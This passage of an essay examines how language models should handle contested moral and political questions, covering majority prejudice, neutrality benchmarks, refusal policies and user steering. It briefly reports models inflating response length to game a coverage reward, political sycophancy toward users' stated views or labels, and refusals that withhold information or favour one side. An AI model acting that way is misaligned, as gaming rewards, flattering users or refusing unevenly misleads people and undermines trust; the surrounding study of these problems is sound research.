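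It is difficult to say which answers are reasonable. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can qualify through either evidence or popularity. The prejudice has 70 percent support, so it easily passes the popularity test. The evidence test works better against prejudices that rest on a factual claim, such as the claim that gay parents harm their children. But a person can believe that homosexuality is wrong without making any claim that evidence could refute.

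Lawyers and philosophers in Britain debated a similar problem after the Wolfenden Report of 1957, which recommended decriminalising private homosexual acts between consenting men. Devlin, an English judge, defended society's right to restrict conduct that most of its members condemn as immoral. In *The Enforcement of Morals*, he argued that a society needs a recognised morality as much as it needs a government, and may use the law to preserve either. As *Devlin Was Right* recounts, the judge James Fitzjames Stephen had started a similar debate with Mill in the 1870s.

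Hart, a legal philosopher, answered that Devlin had failed to separate the morality a group actually holds, which may rest on ignorance or prejudice, from *critical morality*, the moral opinions that people can defend with reasons. Opinion surveys measure only the first. A high score for representativeness therefore means that a model is close to the morality a population holds, but leaves open whether anyone could defend that morality.

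The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also replied to Devlin. According to *Objectivity in law and morality* (2014), he agreed that a community's morality should count, but he looked for it in people's reasons and convictions rather than in whatever they feel in a particular mood at a particular time. In his view, people do not have a genuine moral position if they are only expressing disgust, relying on implausible factual claims, repeating what others say, or holding a trait against someone when it should not matter.

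A developer could try to apply these tests by asking survey respondents for their reasons. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents oppose the minority's right and 30 support it, and 40 of the opponents fail the tests while all the supporters pass. That leaves 30 on each side, so a matched model would deny the right half of the time instead of 70 percent. But some supporters are presumably repeating what others say too, and fair tests would exclude them. The final percentages would depend heavily on who judged the reasons.

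Defenders who make this reply give up the idea that a survey can determine what a model should say. They need a standard for deciding which opinions to include, and demographic data cannot provide one because they measure only how many people hold each opinion.

### Placing rights beyond the vote

A developer might protect a few rights regardless of why people oppose them, and so avoid having to judge everybody's reasons. Constitutions do this when they let a majority set taxes but stop it from banning a minority's religion. Dworkin described rights as "trumps" that individuals hold against otherwise good reasons for a collective decision.

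Dworkin did not rank justice above majority opinion in every case, however. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, explains Dworkin's view of how judges should decide cases. A judge first discards interpretations of the law that fit past decisions too poorly. She then chooses the remaining interpretation that shows the law in its best moral light, considering both abstract justice and fairness to the political community's views. When the two conflict, she has to decide which should prevail in that kind of case, and the size of the majority does not settle the question.

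Caputo would adapt the idea to *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a developer writes down principles and trains a model to judge its own answers by them. In the versions he discusses, all the principles rank equally. He would rank some, such as justice and equality, above the rest and use them to guide how the model applies the others. A model built this way could match public opinion on taxes and still refuse to deny the minority its right.

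Dworkin also gave a reason for discounting some of the majority's wishes. He distinguished *personal preferences*, which concern a person's own life, from *external preferences*, which concern what other people should have. A gay man's wish to marry is personal, and his neighbour's wish to forbid it is external. If a government gives weight to both, the man's prospects depend partly on how much his neighbours respect him.

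In the worked example, discarding external preferences would leave only the 5 percent whose right is at stake, all of whom favour it. It would also exclude the 25 percent of the population who support the right but don't belong to the minority. The method is of little use when people disagree about who is affected, which is a large part of the dispute over abortion.

If the public chooses which rights to protect, the majority may leave out those that a minority most needs. In 2023, Anthropic invited 1,000 people to propose and vote on principles for a model, and turned the results into 75 principles. Participants were strongly divided over whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Caputo objects that the principles a majority preferred would govern the model even for people who had rejected them, and that such a process cannot balance democracy with minority rights.

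Yet the model trained on the public's principles did about as well on general tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that public influence need not make a model more prejudiced. People may give better answers when asked which rules a model should follow than when asked what they think of their neighbours.

Whoever chooses the rights, this reply accepts that a model should give some answers even if nearly everybody disagrees with them. Representativeness then applies only to questions that the protected rights leave open.

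### The prejudices of an elite

The people who write and interpret rights can be prejudiced too. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court could have protected Carrie Buck from the state, but it upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people against their will. A high-minded principle of public welfare led Justice Holmes, who wrote the opinion, to this terrible decision. Caputo reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism that Holmes relied on this very general principle without testing it against narrower ones.

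Technology companies have made less dramatic mistakes of this kind. Kazeev and Phan mention commercial image-recognition systems that failed more often on women's and darker-skinned faces, although no majority had asked for that.

Matching a model's answers to public opinion can reduce a prejudice that is more common among a developer's staff or annotators than among the public, but it can also increase one that the public holds more widely. Suppose a model is dismissive of religious people in 40 percent of its answers on religion, while only 10 percent of the public share that attitude. Matching would reduce the dismissive answers to 10 percent. If the same model denied a minority's right in 20 percent of its answers on that question, and 70 percent of the public would deny it, matching would raise that share to 70 percent.

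Kazeev and Phan argue that, in practice, a model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows the preferences of whichever annotators the developer's budget happened to reach. The developer then gets the prejudices of a small group and can present them as the will of the public. A good national survey would avoid this problem, but it would still contain the public's prejudices.

Elite prejudice is a good reason not to trust developers blindly, but it does not show that the public should have the final say. Anyone who claims that matching public opinion would reduce prejudice overall has to identify the prejudices of both groups and compare how much harm they do. That comparison again requires a standard that neither group's opinions can supply.

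### Who decides what counts as prejudice

Neuman argues that every finding of bias relies on some idea of how people ought to be treated. A model that consistently stresses rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect cosmopolitan liberalism, or the professional norms of the universities and companies that produce such models. Those values may be defensible, but calling the model unbiased would treat one historical morality as the neutral standard for judging all others. A devout Jordanian, for example, could reasonably suspect that foreign engineers are labeling her religion as prejudice.

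Letting a representative panel define prejudice does not solve this problem. If 70 percent of the population would deny the minority's right, a random panel of 101 people will have a majority against that right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The panel would probably rule that its own opinion is not a prejudice, unless discussion changed its members' minds.

Neuman suggests a test that requires less agreement about values. It changes the group in a question, keeps the circumstances the same, and checks whether the answer changes. If a model's answer allows a landlord to turn away a Muslim couple but not a Christian couple with the same income and references, religion is serving as a reason in itself. Neuman would also ask whether the principles behind a judgment remain defensible when the groups' identities, interests and relative numbers change.

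The simple form of the test catches many prejudices but misses those that people can express as a general rule. The rule "Nobody may marry a person of the same sex" applies to everyone in the same words, but only some people lose anything by it. The test can also give false alarms, because treating people differently is sometimes a necessary accommodation, as when an employer changes a shift for a worker's religious holiday.

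A single opinion that was both popular and prejudiced is enough to support the objection to a purely demographic standard, even if people disagree about borderline cases. Anyone who thinks racial segregation was wrong even where most people supported it already judges opinions by something other than their popularity. Someone who refuses to judge opinions this way can still report that a model differs from the public, but cannot say that neglecting some groups wrongs them, since that is also a moral judgment.

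### Opinions that are changing

A survey also records opinion at a single moment. Distribution matching tends to keep the balance of public opinion stable, which is a strange goal when most people are prejudiced. A reforming idea usually starts with few supporters, so a distribution-matched model will seldom generate a defense of it, and a majority-matched model never will.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of a similar effect. In their model, every person has a personal assistant that learns the person's values and then influences them. Leaving out the influence of friends and random variation, a person's values *V* change at each step by

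$$\alpha(M - V) + w(E - V)$$

Here *M* is the assistant's picture of the person's values, which is always slightly out of date, and *E* is the values that suit current conditions. The strength of the assistant's influence is α, and *w* is how fast the person learns from the world around them. The assistant's influence moves the person's values back toward *M*, while experience moves them toward *E*.

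If conditions drift steadily and the assistant updates its picture by a fraction λ of the gap at each step, the person ends up behind by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

steps. With the values that Tomašev and colleagues used as defaults for λ and *w* (0.1 and 0.05), a person whose assistant has no influence is 20 steps behind. With their default α of 0.1, the delay is 40 steps, and with an α of 0.5 it is 120.

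Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in norms. The stronger the assistants' influence, the longer people took to adapt. In one simulation with a very large change, people with strongly influential assistants remained stuck in their old values and kept using the assistants, which still agreed with them. The delay was shorter when assistants updated their picture of the user faster.

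A model matched to a survey would update much more slowly than these assistants. Suppose norms move from 0 to 1 and the model keeps pulling people toward the old survey result, 0. With the same default values, people settle where 0.1 × (0 − *V*) + 0.05 × (1 − *V*) = 0, which gives *V* = 1/3, or a third of the change. If the developer then matches the model to a new survey, people make 56 percent of the change, and 70 percent after another survey. The World Values Survey has appeared about every six years, so two new surveys would take about twelve years.

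These figures are only illustrative, since Tomašev and colleagues modelled assistants that follow each user's own past and chose the strength of the influence instead of measuring it. Experiments on whether chatbots change opinions when they aren't instructed to persuade have also produced conflicting results, so the real effect of a matched model could be small. More frequent surveys would shorten the delay, but a matched model would still be no more tolerant than the people in the latest survey.

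The argument also does not assume that norms always improve. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that the values that suit current conditions are morally better, and they note that resisting a social change may sometimes be morally necessary. If a country were becoming more prejudiced, a developer that failed to update its model would do some good, because a model based on an outdated survey would slow the decline.

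## Neutrality, balance and declining to give an opinion

A developer that does not want its model to repeat the prejudices of the public or of its own staff can try to stop the model from taking sides. Many users seem to want this. The Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed chatbots' political answers to 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views, so the demand for neutrality may depend on how researchers ask. It also depends on what "neutral" means, because developers and critics use the word for three different policies.

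### Abstention, balance and Overton pluralism

Suppose a user asks whether the US government should impose stricter gun control or protect a broad Second Amendment right to own weapons.

A model that abstains gives no opinion. It may refuse to discuss the question, or it may reply with related information, such as the wording of the Second Amendment. Fisher and colleagues call this milder form *avoidance*. In their example, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model says only that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. Even a factual reply can seem to favour one side. If the model says that schools currently get 30 percent, some users will think it is endorsing that figure.

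A model that practises balance gives equal space to the arguments for stricter gun laws and for gun rights. A developer can also apply balance across conversations instead of within each one, which Fisher and colleagues call *uniform neutrality*. If the model praises Obama when a user asks about him, it should be as generous when a user asks about Trump. Such a model could express many opinions and still treat the two parties alike.

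Overton pluralism requires finding out how many reasonable positions there are. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked a sample of Americans about gun laws and found six distinct viewpoints. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws, while about 5 percent accepted the need for regulation but also affirmed Second Amendment rights. A balanced answer that presented only the two familiar sides could leave out four of the six viewpoints.

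None of these policies makes a model representative. A model that always abstains has no distribution of opinions to compare with any population's. The other two policies can give a view held by 5 percent of people as much space as one held by 61 percent.

### Maximum equal approval

Balance is hard to check because people on opposite sides will disagree about whether an answer was fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes using that disagreement to measure balance.

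He first rejects a simpler definition, that a neutral model never changes anyone's mind. A developer could aim for this by asking people how they intend to vote before and after a conversation, and training the model to reduce the difference. But the model would do best by preventing people from changing their minds. If the facts favoured one candidate, it would have to hide them, argue against them or lie. Requiring truthful answers isn't enough either, since a careful selection of true facts can mislead.

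Stray's alternative is *maximum equal approval*. People on each side of a dispute read an answer and say whether it fairly includes their perspective, knowing that it may include others. The developer looks for the answer that the most people approve of, with the same percentage approving on every side.

Suppose 80 percent of people who want stricter gun laws approve of answer A, but only 50 percent of people who oppose them do. Answer B gets 65 percent approval from each side. B is more neutral, although the two sides' percentages average 65 for both answers.

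Maximum equal approval does not depend on the sizes of the two sides. If 80 percent of the public wanted stricter laws, overall approval would be 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 percent for A and still 65 percent for B. A developer who counted approvals in a representative sample would choose A. Unlike majority matching, maximum equal approval therefore protects a minority from being outvoted on whether an answer treats it fairly.

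The two halves of the definition can conflict. Suppose the only choices were an answer with 90 percent approval from one side and 60 percent from the other, and an answer with 55 percent from each. Strict equality would mean choosing the second, although both sides like it less. It seems more sensible to choose the answer with the highest approval on its less satisfied side. That rule still ranks B above A, and it avoids making everybody worse off for the sake of equality.

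A side could also exploit the method by approving only of answers that leave out its opponents' arguments. Every fair answer would then get low approval from that side, which would push the developer toward unfair ones. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a side. With two sides, people with the mixed viewpoint on guns have no separate say, but with six they have as much say as the 61 percent. Stray regards the method as a democratic default for cases where nobody has better knowledge, and as a numerical version of Wikipedia's policy of writing from a "neutral point of view". He does not claim that it always finds the ideal answer.

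### Measuring how many views an answer covers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a similar idea to measure Overton pluralism in eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, works as follows:

1. Each of 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, gets three of 60 questions and writes a short statement of their own view on each.
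2. They read all eight models' answers and rate how well each one represents their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They vote on at least ten statements by other participants. A program puts people who vote alike into groups, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
4. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. The model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

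An answer to the gun question that covered only stricter laws and the mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same answer would score about 0.66 on a weighted version that counts people instead of viewpoints.

The eight models' coverage scores averaged 0.39, and even the best model left most viewpoints uncovered. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it raised the score only to 0.687, so almost a third of the viewpoints were missing from every model's answers.

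A model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, and the average was 0.48. Models can therefore leave both minorities and the majority unsatisfied. This may be partly because people who share a view still disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach in a large group.

The researchers also compared their scores with the Stanford and Dartmouth ratings of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41, but the comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance. Still, there is good reason to expect the two measures to differ, because a vague centrist answer can seem impartial while leaving out nearly everyone's actual opinion, and an answer that includes unfamiliar opinions can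 seem biased.

The score also depends on whose viewpoints the researchers collect. Wu and Bodhwani point out that whoever judges which perspectives are reasonable determines whose Overton window a benchmark measures. OvertonBench's participants were in the United States, so a model could cover all six American views on guns and still omit what most people elsewhere think.

### Training a model to cover more views

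Developers can instruct a model to include several perspectives, but this has had limited success. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this without being asked. They began with a dataset of social situations and the moral perspectives people might have on each, and refined it until each situation had at least five distinct ones.

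In training, the model writes several responses to the same situation. Each response contains a list of perspectives and a readable summary. A program scores the list, and the training makes responses with above-average scores more likely. The score has three parts:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, is the share of the dataset's perspectives that the response includes.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3 points, is the share of the response's own perspectives that are distinct from one another.
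- **Format**, worth up to 0.2 points, rewards the model for keeping to the required layout.

Suppose the dataset has five perspectives on a situation and the model lists six. Four of the six match perspectives in the dataset, and two of the six are rewordings of each other. The model's coverage is 4/5 and its uniqueness is 5/6. The program pairs each of the model's perspectives with at most one from the dataset, so repeating an idea doesn't increase coverage.

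Without the uniqueness reward, the responses kept getting longer, because writing more was a way to raise coverage. When uniqueness was given the same weight as coverage, one model's coverage score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7, because it listed perspectives that differed from one another but were not the ones in the dataset.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a coverage score of 27.3 with an explicit instruction before training and 47.2 without one after training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the instruction, the same score as Modular Pluralism, which combines several community models.

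Fu and colleagues describe these results as coverage of human perspectives, but a language model wrote the perspectives in the dataset and people only reviewed them. The OvertonBench questions are a better test because they come from outside the training data. Fu and colleagues used an adjusted version in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, judged the answers. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.337 to 0.428, so the training carried over to new questions. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, and no model covered half of the viewpoints.

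### Thirty-word answers about American politics

The models people use may be less neutral than their developers intend. In June 2026, Schaul tested six of them with questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study. In that study, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, for 18 of 30 questions users perceived nearly all of the 24 models' answers as left-leaning.

Schaul sorted each answer by whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the model versions, and Business Today the full breakdown for four of them:

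| Share of answers | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50 percent. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in 3 percent of its answers, but that was a single answer, so small differences between models mean little.

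The instructions limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves about 15 words for each side. The original study used the same instructions but allowed longer answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more space for context. This is a fair objection, because a model that would have mentioned the other side in a second paragraph couldn't write one. But Gemini fitted both sides into nearly all of its answers, so the limit didn't force any model to be one-sided. The test shows what a model leaves out when it has to be brief, which matters to anyone who asks for a short answer.

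The categories are also coarse. An answer with 25 words for one side and five for the other counts as "both sides", so Gemini's 93 percent does not prove equal treatment. One reporter sorted the answers by hand. As a check, Schaul put each question to each model five times and had another language model sort the answers. That model agreed with the reporter 98 percent of the time, and the shares stayed fairly stable. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

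### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more freedom in how they responded. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, combined 107 policy proposals from the Swedish election campaign with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. They wrote a neutral version of each request, one in favour of the proposal and one against it. Six models produced 148,302 responses in Swedish, which Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted by how far they supported or opposed the proposal.

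The table shows how many of the 107 proposals led to mostly supportive or mostly balanced texts when the request was neutral. The last column gives the number of proposals for which no single category reached half of a model's responses.

| Model | Supportive | Balanced | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
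| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six in this test, although it had been the most one-sided in the American test. The longer texts probably explain part of this, but the country, language, tasks and sorting also differed, and the two tests may have used different versions of the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was often one-sided in both tests, so longer texts did not make every model balanced.

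Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result as good news. The researchers compared each model's texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences were too small to show that any model favoured a party.

There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, and Bruinsma and colleagues say that the selection and wording of the proposals may be partly responsible. Their example of a neutral request asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which most writers would take as a request to argue in favour. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, which left-wing parties support,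 and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which right-wing parties support. A model that supports whatever proposal it is asked to write about will agree with both left and right, and so look centrist.

A perfectly balanced model would be closer to some parties than to others. The parties' positions could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model at 0 would be closest to whichever party avoided strong positions, whatever that party stood for.

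Averages can also hide one-sided texts. Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender, which looks like mild opposition, but only 25 of its 77 responses, about a third, were balanced. Another 37 were against, 12 were in favour and three were refusals. The kind of response a user got depended on the writing task.

Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender, where it usually took the more conservative side. When a request specified a side, all six models usually complied, with rates of 83 to 93 percent for requests to support a proposal and 97 to 99 percent for requests to oppose it. Refusals made up 0.9 percent of all responses. The researchers had not yet finished checking the automatic sorting against human judgments, and they did not test conversations in which the model knows something about the user.

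A Danish test from early 2026 required models to take positions on statements from questionnaires that match voters with candidates (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). This method can show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but not whether it would have taken a position without being told to.

### What companies and the US government promise

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two rules from one version: "Assume an objective point of view" and a rule to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Users can change both defaults. OpenAI does not extend this neutrality to everything, since its *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to its mission.

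OpenAI has also built a test for political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the test checks whether a model acts as if it had political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side of a contested topic. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias. The three checks also measure different things, since a model could pass the first by declining to give an opinion but would need to give a balanced answer to pass the last.

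Other developers make different promises. A Google spokesperson told Schaul that the company designs Gemini to give "balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology". Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. Fisher and colleagues report that Anthropic has also used hidden instructions for its models to avoid subjective political questions, which is closer to abstention.

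President Trump signed an executive order requiring the AI models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Schaul reports that some Democrats feared the order would push AI to the right.

These promises could lead to different models. A model that refused every political question would treat all viewpoints equally and would presumably count as nonpartisan, but it would not give the balanced responses that Google promises. If one party is wrong about a fact, an "objective" answer will favour the other party rather than give both equal credit. A buyer or regulator that wants neutrality needs to say which of these policies it means and how it will test for it.

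### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be completely neutral. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because an answer's consequences and a developer's intentions are uncertain. There are also technical obstacles, since training text and annotators have biases, and a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular conversation.

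These arguments rule out neutrality between all possible values, but most people who complain about a chatbot want something more modest. A summary of the arguments about the euro can be fair to supporters and opponents, even if it assumes that democratic debate is a good thing. Fisher and colleagues accept this. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and suggest eight ways to approximate it:

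| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model does not answer | Frustrates users and may withhold something they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information only | Can confuse users or hint at an opinion |
| Reasonable pluralism | The answer includes all reasonable views | Long answers, and disputes about what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
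| Uniform neutrality | All users and comparable topics get the same treatment | No personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own views | Can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Needs real variety, and can confuse users |

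Reasonable pluralism is close to Overton pluralism. For system transparency, the researchers propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions and their likely sources, and would differ between countries. This would be cheap compared with retraining a model. But in earlier experiments with slanted chatbots, noticing the slant did not reliably protect people from it.

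Neutrality through diversity is the most ambitious of the eight approaches because it would let every model express opinions. The models now on the market don't yet provide that diversity. Even Grok and Arya gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in Schaul's test.

### Refusing to answer

Critics object that refusal, which seems the safest of these techniques, also favours a side. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position helps whoever is already stronger. If most people in a country believe a minority should not have some right, a model that declines to discuss the matter leaves that belief unchallenged. Refusal could even prevent members of the minority from learning their legal rights.

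Part of this problem is easy to solve. A model can decline to say what the law *should* be and still explain what it is, so a refusal need not withhold information. The rest of the objection assumes that a model has a duty to oppose the stronger side. Without that duty, a chatbot that gives no opinion on the euro does no more for the currency's opponents than a dictionary does. Someone may well believe in such a duty when the stronger side is unjust, but they should then say that they are asking for moral correction.

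Uneven refusal is a more serious fault. A model that refuses to write a speech against immigration but agrees to write one in favour takes a side without stating an opinion. Developers can detect this by making the same request for both sides and comparing the results, much as the Swedish study did with its requests for and against each proposal. They would have to sort the requests by political direction rather than by whether they support or oppose something, because opposing a wealth tax and supporting lower taxes are both right-wing positions.

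### Choosing the contested questions

Neutrality applies only to contested questions, and somebody has to decide which questions are contested. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree that would sort questions before the model answers. They admit that it would struggle with factual questions that are politically disputed, such as whether human activity causes climate change.

The researchers' own tests include such decisions. They wrote 48 questions based on the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and treated a direct answer as the right response, though they describe their choice of desired responses as subjective. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, responded differently. GPT-4o answered directly 65 percent of the time, while Claude presented several viewpoints in 69 percent of its answers and avoided the question in 17 percent. Whether Claude's answers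 were evasive or properly neutral depends on whether human rights are settled.

Which questions call for neutrality also depends on the country. The American test asked about the death penalty, and a model that opposed it scored lower on neutrality. None of the 107 proposals in the Swedish study mentions the death penalty, because it was not an issue in the election. A developer that sells one model in both countries must either present the question to Swedes as an open debate, though they are not debating it, or give Americans an answer that many of them reject.

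A developer could use surveys to decide which questions are contested, for example those with at least 20 percent of people on each side. That would be consistent, but it would bring back the problem of majority prejudice, because the model would become neutral about a minority's rights once enough people opposed them. If the developer instead exempts certain rights and facts from neutrality, it makes a value judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticises OpenAI for implying that a model can supply "important context" without entering into controversy. The best a developer can do is probably to publish its list of exempt questions with reasons, so that people who disagree can challenge them.

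### Giving falsehood and prejudice equal room

Balance is also a problem when one side has much better evidence. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", in which weak positions appear as credible as strong ones. When Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, namely that conquest could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that including them for balance would make facts and basic rights seem like matters of opinion.

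Many political questions combine a factual dispute with a moral one, and a model can treat the two differently. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the original study, told Schaul that people have to take the facts and then add their values. A model can state plainly that a vaccine is safe and then present both sides of whether the government should make it compulsory. People who doubt the vaccine would get a fair account of the argument about freedom, but no support for their doubts about its safety.

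Some moral positions don't depend on any factual mistake, such as the view that one religious group deserves fewer rights. A model can describe such a view and attribute it to the people who hold it without endorsing it. But a reader who sees it beside its opposite, at equal length and in the same tone, will reasonably conclude that both are respectable. For some questions that is the wrong impression to give, and a rule of balance can't identify which questions those are.

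Leaving out an unpopular argument also has drawbacks. Users who know the argument will notice its absence and may trust the model less on other subjects, and those who don't know it will be less prepared when they meet it elsewhere.

### Models that must act

All three policies were designed for conversation, and they work less well when a model has to produce something one-sided or make a decision. Several tasks in the Swedish study are already hard to do under these policies. A manifesto has to argue for a position, so it can't give equal room to every viewpoint, and a social media caption is too short to present six viewpoints.

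Suppose a newspaper uses a model to moderate its readers' comments, and someone writes that the government should deport foreigners immediately, even for minor crimes. The model has to either publish the comment or withhold it. Presenting both sides of that choice wouldn't settle it, and if the model passes the decision to a human editor, the comment stays unpublished in the meantime.

Of the forms of neutrality discussed here, only uniform neutrality still applies. If the model publishes the comment, it should also publish one that argues for open borders in equally strong language. The newspaper can test this by reversing the politics of a comment and checking whether the decision changes. The newspaper still needs a rule about how harsh a comment can be before the model removes it. A strict rule will remove more comments from whichever side tends to write more harshly, and a lenient one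 will expose their targets to more abuse.

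## Letting users and communities steer the model

The newspaper could write its own rule about harsh comments and give it to the model. Steerable pluralism lets users and communities, as well as deployers, make this kind of choice on contested questions in general.

### Methods of steering

The simplest method is to state a perspective in the prompt. A user can ask the model to assess a surveillance law from the standpoint of a civil-rights activist. A deployer can put similar instructions in the *system prompt*, which the model receives before every conversation and users normally don't see. These may give the model a persona, such as a cautious financial adviser, or tell it to follow a company's policy.

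Developers can also build reward models for particular people instead of one for everybody. The method in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) infers a persona from the choices a person has made between pairs of answers, then uses it to predict which new answers that person would prefer. For communities, Modular Pluralism can select the small model that best fits the requested perspective instead of averaging all six.

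A *value profile* describes what matters to a person across many situations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, take profiles from a 57-item questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It covers 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and power. For each request, their method works as follows:

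1. Express each of the person's scores as a distance from that person's own average, so that a positive number marks a value they put above most others.
2. Have a language model rate each value's relevance to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. Multiply the two numbers and keep the two values with the highest products.
4. Tell the model to give priority to those two, and less weight to relevant values with negative scores.

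Suppose the woman who wonders whether to move her father into a care home scores 1.2 above her average on caring, 0.8 above on tradition and 0.6 below on independence, and the relevance of these values is 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, so the model would emphasise caring and tradition and give less weight to her independence.

### Chosen and inferred perspectives

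The woman in this example filled in a questionnaire. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes *implicit personalization*, in which models instead infer a user's background from hints in the prompt and change their answers to fit. A user who mentions her church choir while asking about school funding has said nothing about her politics. If the model gives her a conservative answer because she mentioned the choir, she can't object, since she doesn't know it made an inference.

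*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a user's stated opinion from that of the user's political label. The study gave 13 models news items based on 450 political dilemmas. Some prompts added a first-person opinion with no clue to the user's identity. Others added only a description of the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", from a Pew classification of Americans. Some models shifted more in response to opinions and others in response to labels, so a developer who tests for only one effect can miss the other. Giving a model its own political persona moved its starting position but did little to reduce the user's influence.

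### The case for steering

A steerable model could answer Democrats and Republicans differently on abortion, so the developer doesn't have to choose one reference population.

Steering also suits requests for advice. A steered model can start from the priorities of the woman with the sick father instead of giving her a randomly drawn opinion. This would matter quite often. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations and found a conflict between values in 25 percent of those that sought personal advice.

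A user who chooses the model's norms has no grounds to complain that the developer imposed them. Letting users steer the model therefore answers the argument from coercion more directly than a survey does, provided that the choice is real and the model follows it.

### Steering by demographic group

Early models followed such choices poorly. Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer models toward the views of 22 American groups on 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA. They told the model which group to represent through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they counted only the method that worked best, which favoured the models. Most models moved modestly closer to the group's views, but none of the disparities between groups disappeared. A model's match often improved by about the same amount for every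 group, so it still matched the same groups worse than others.

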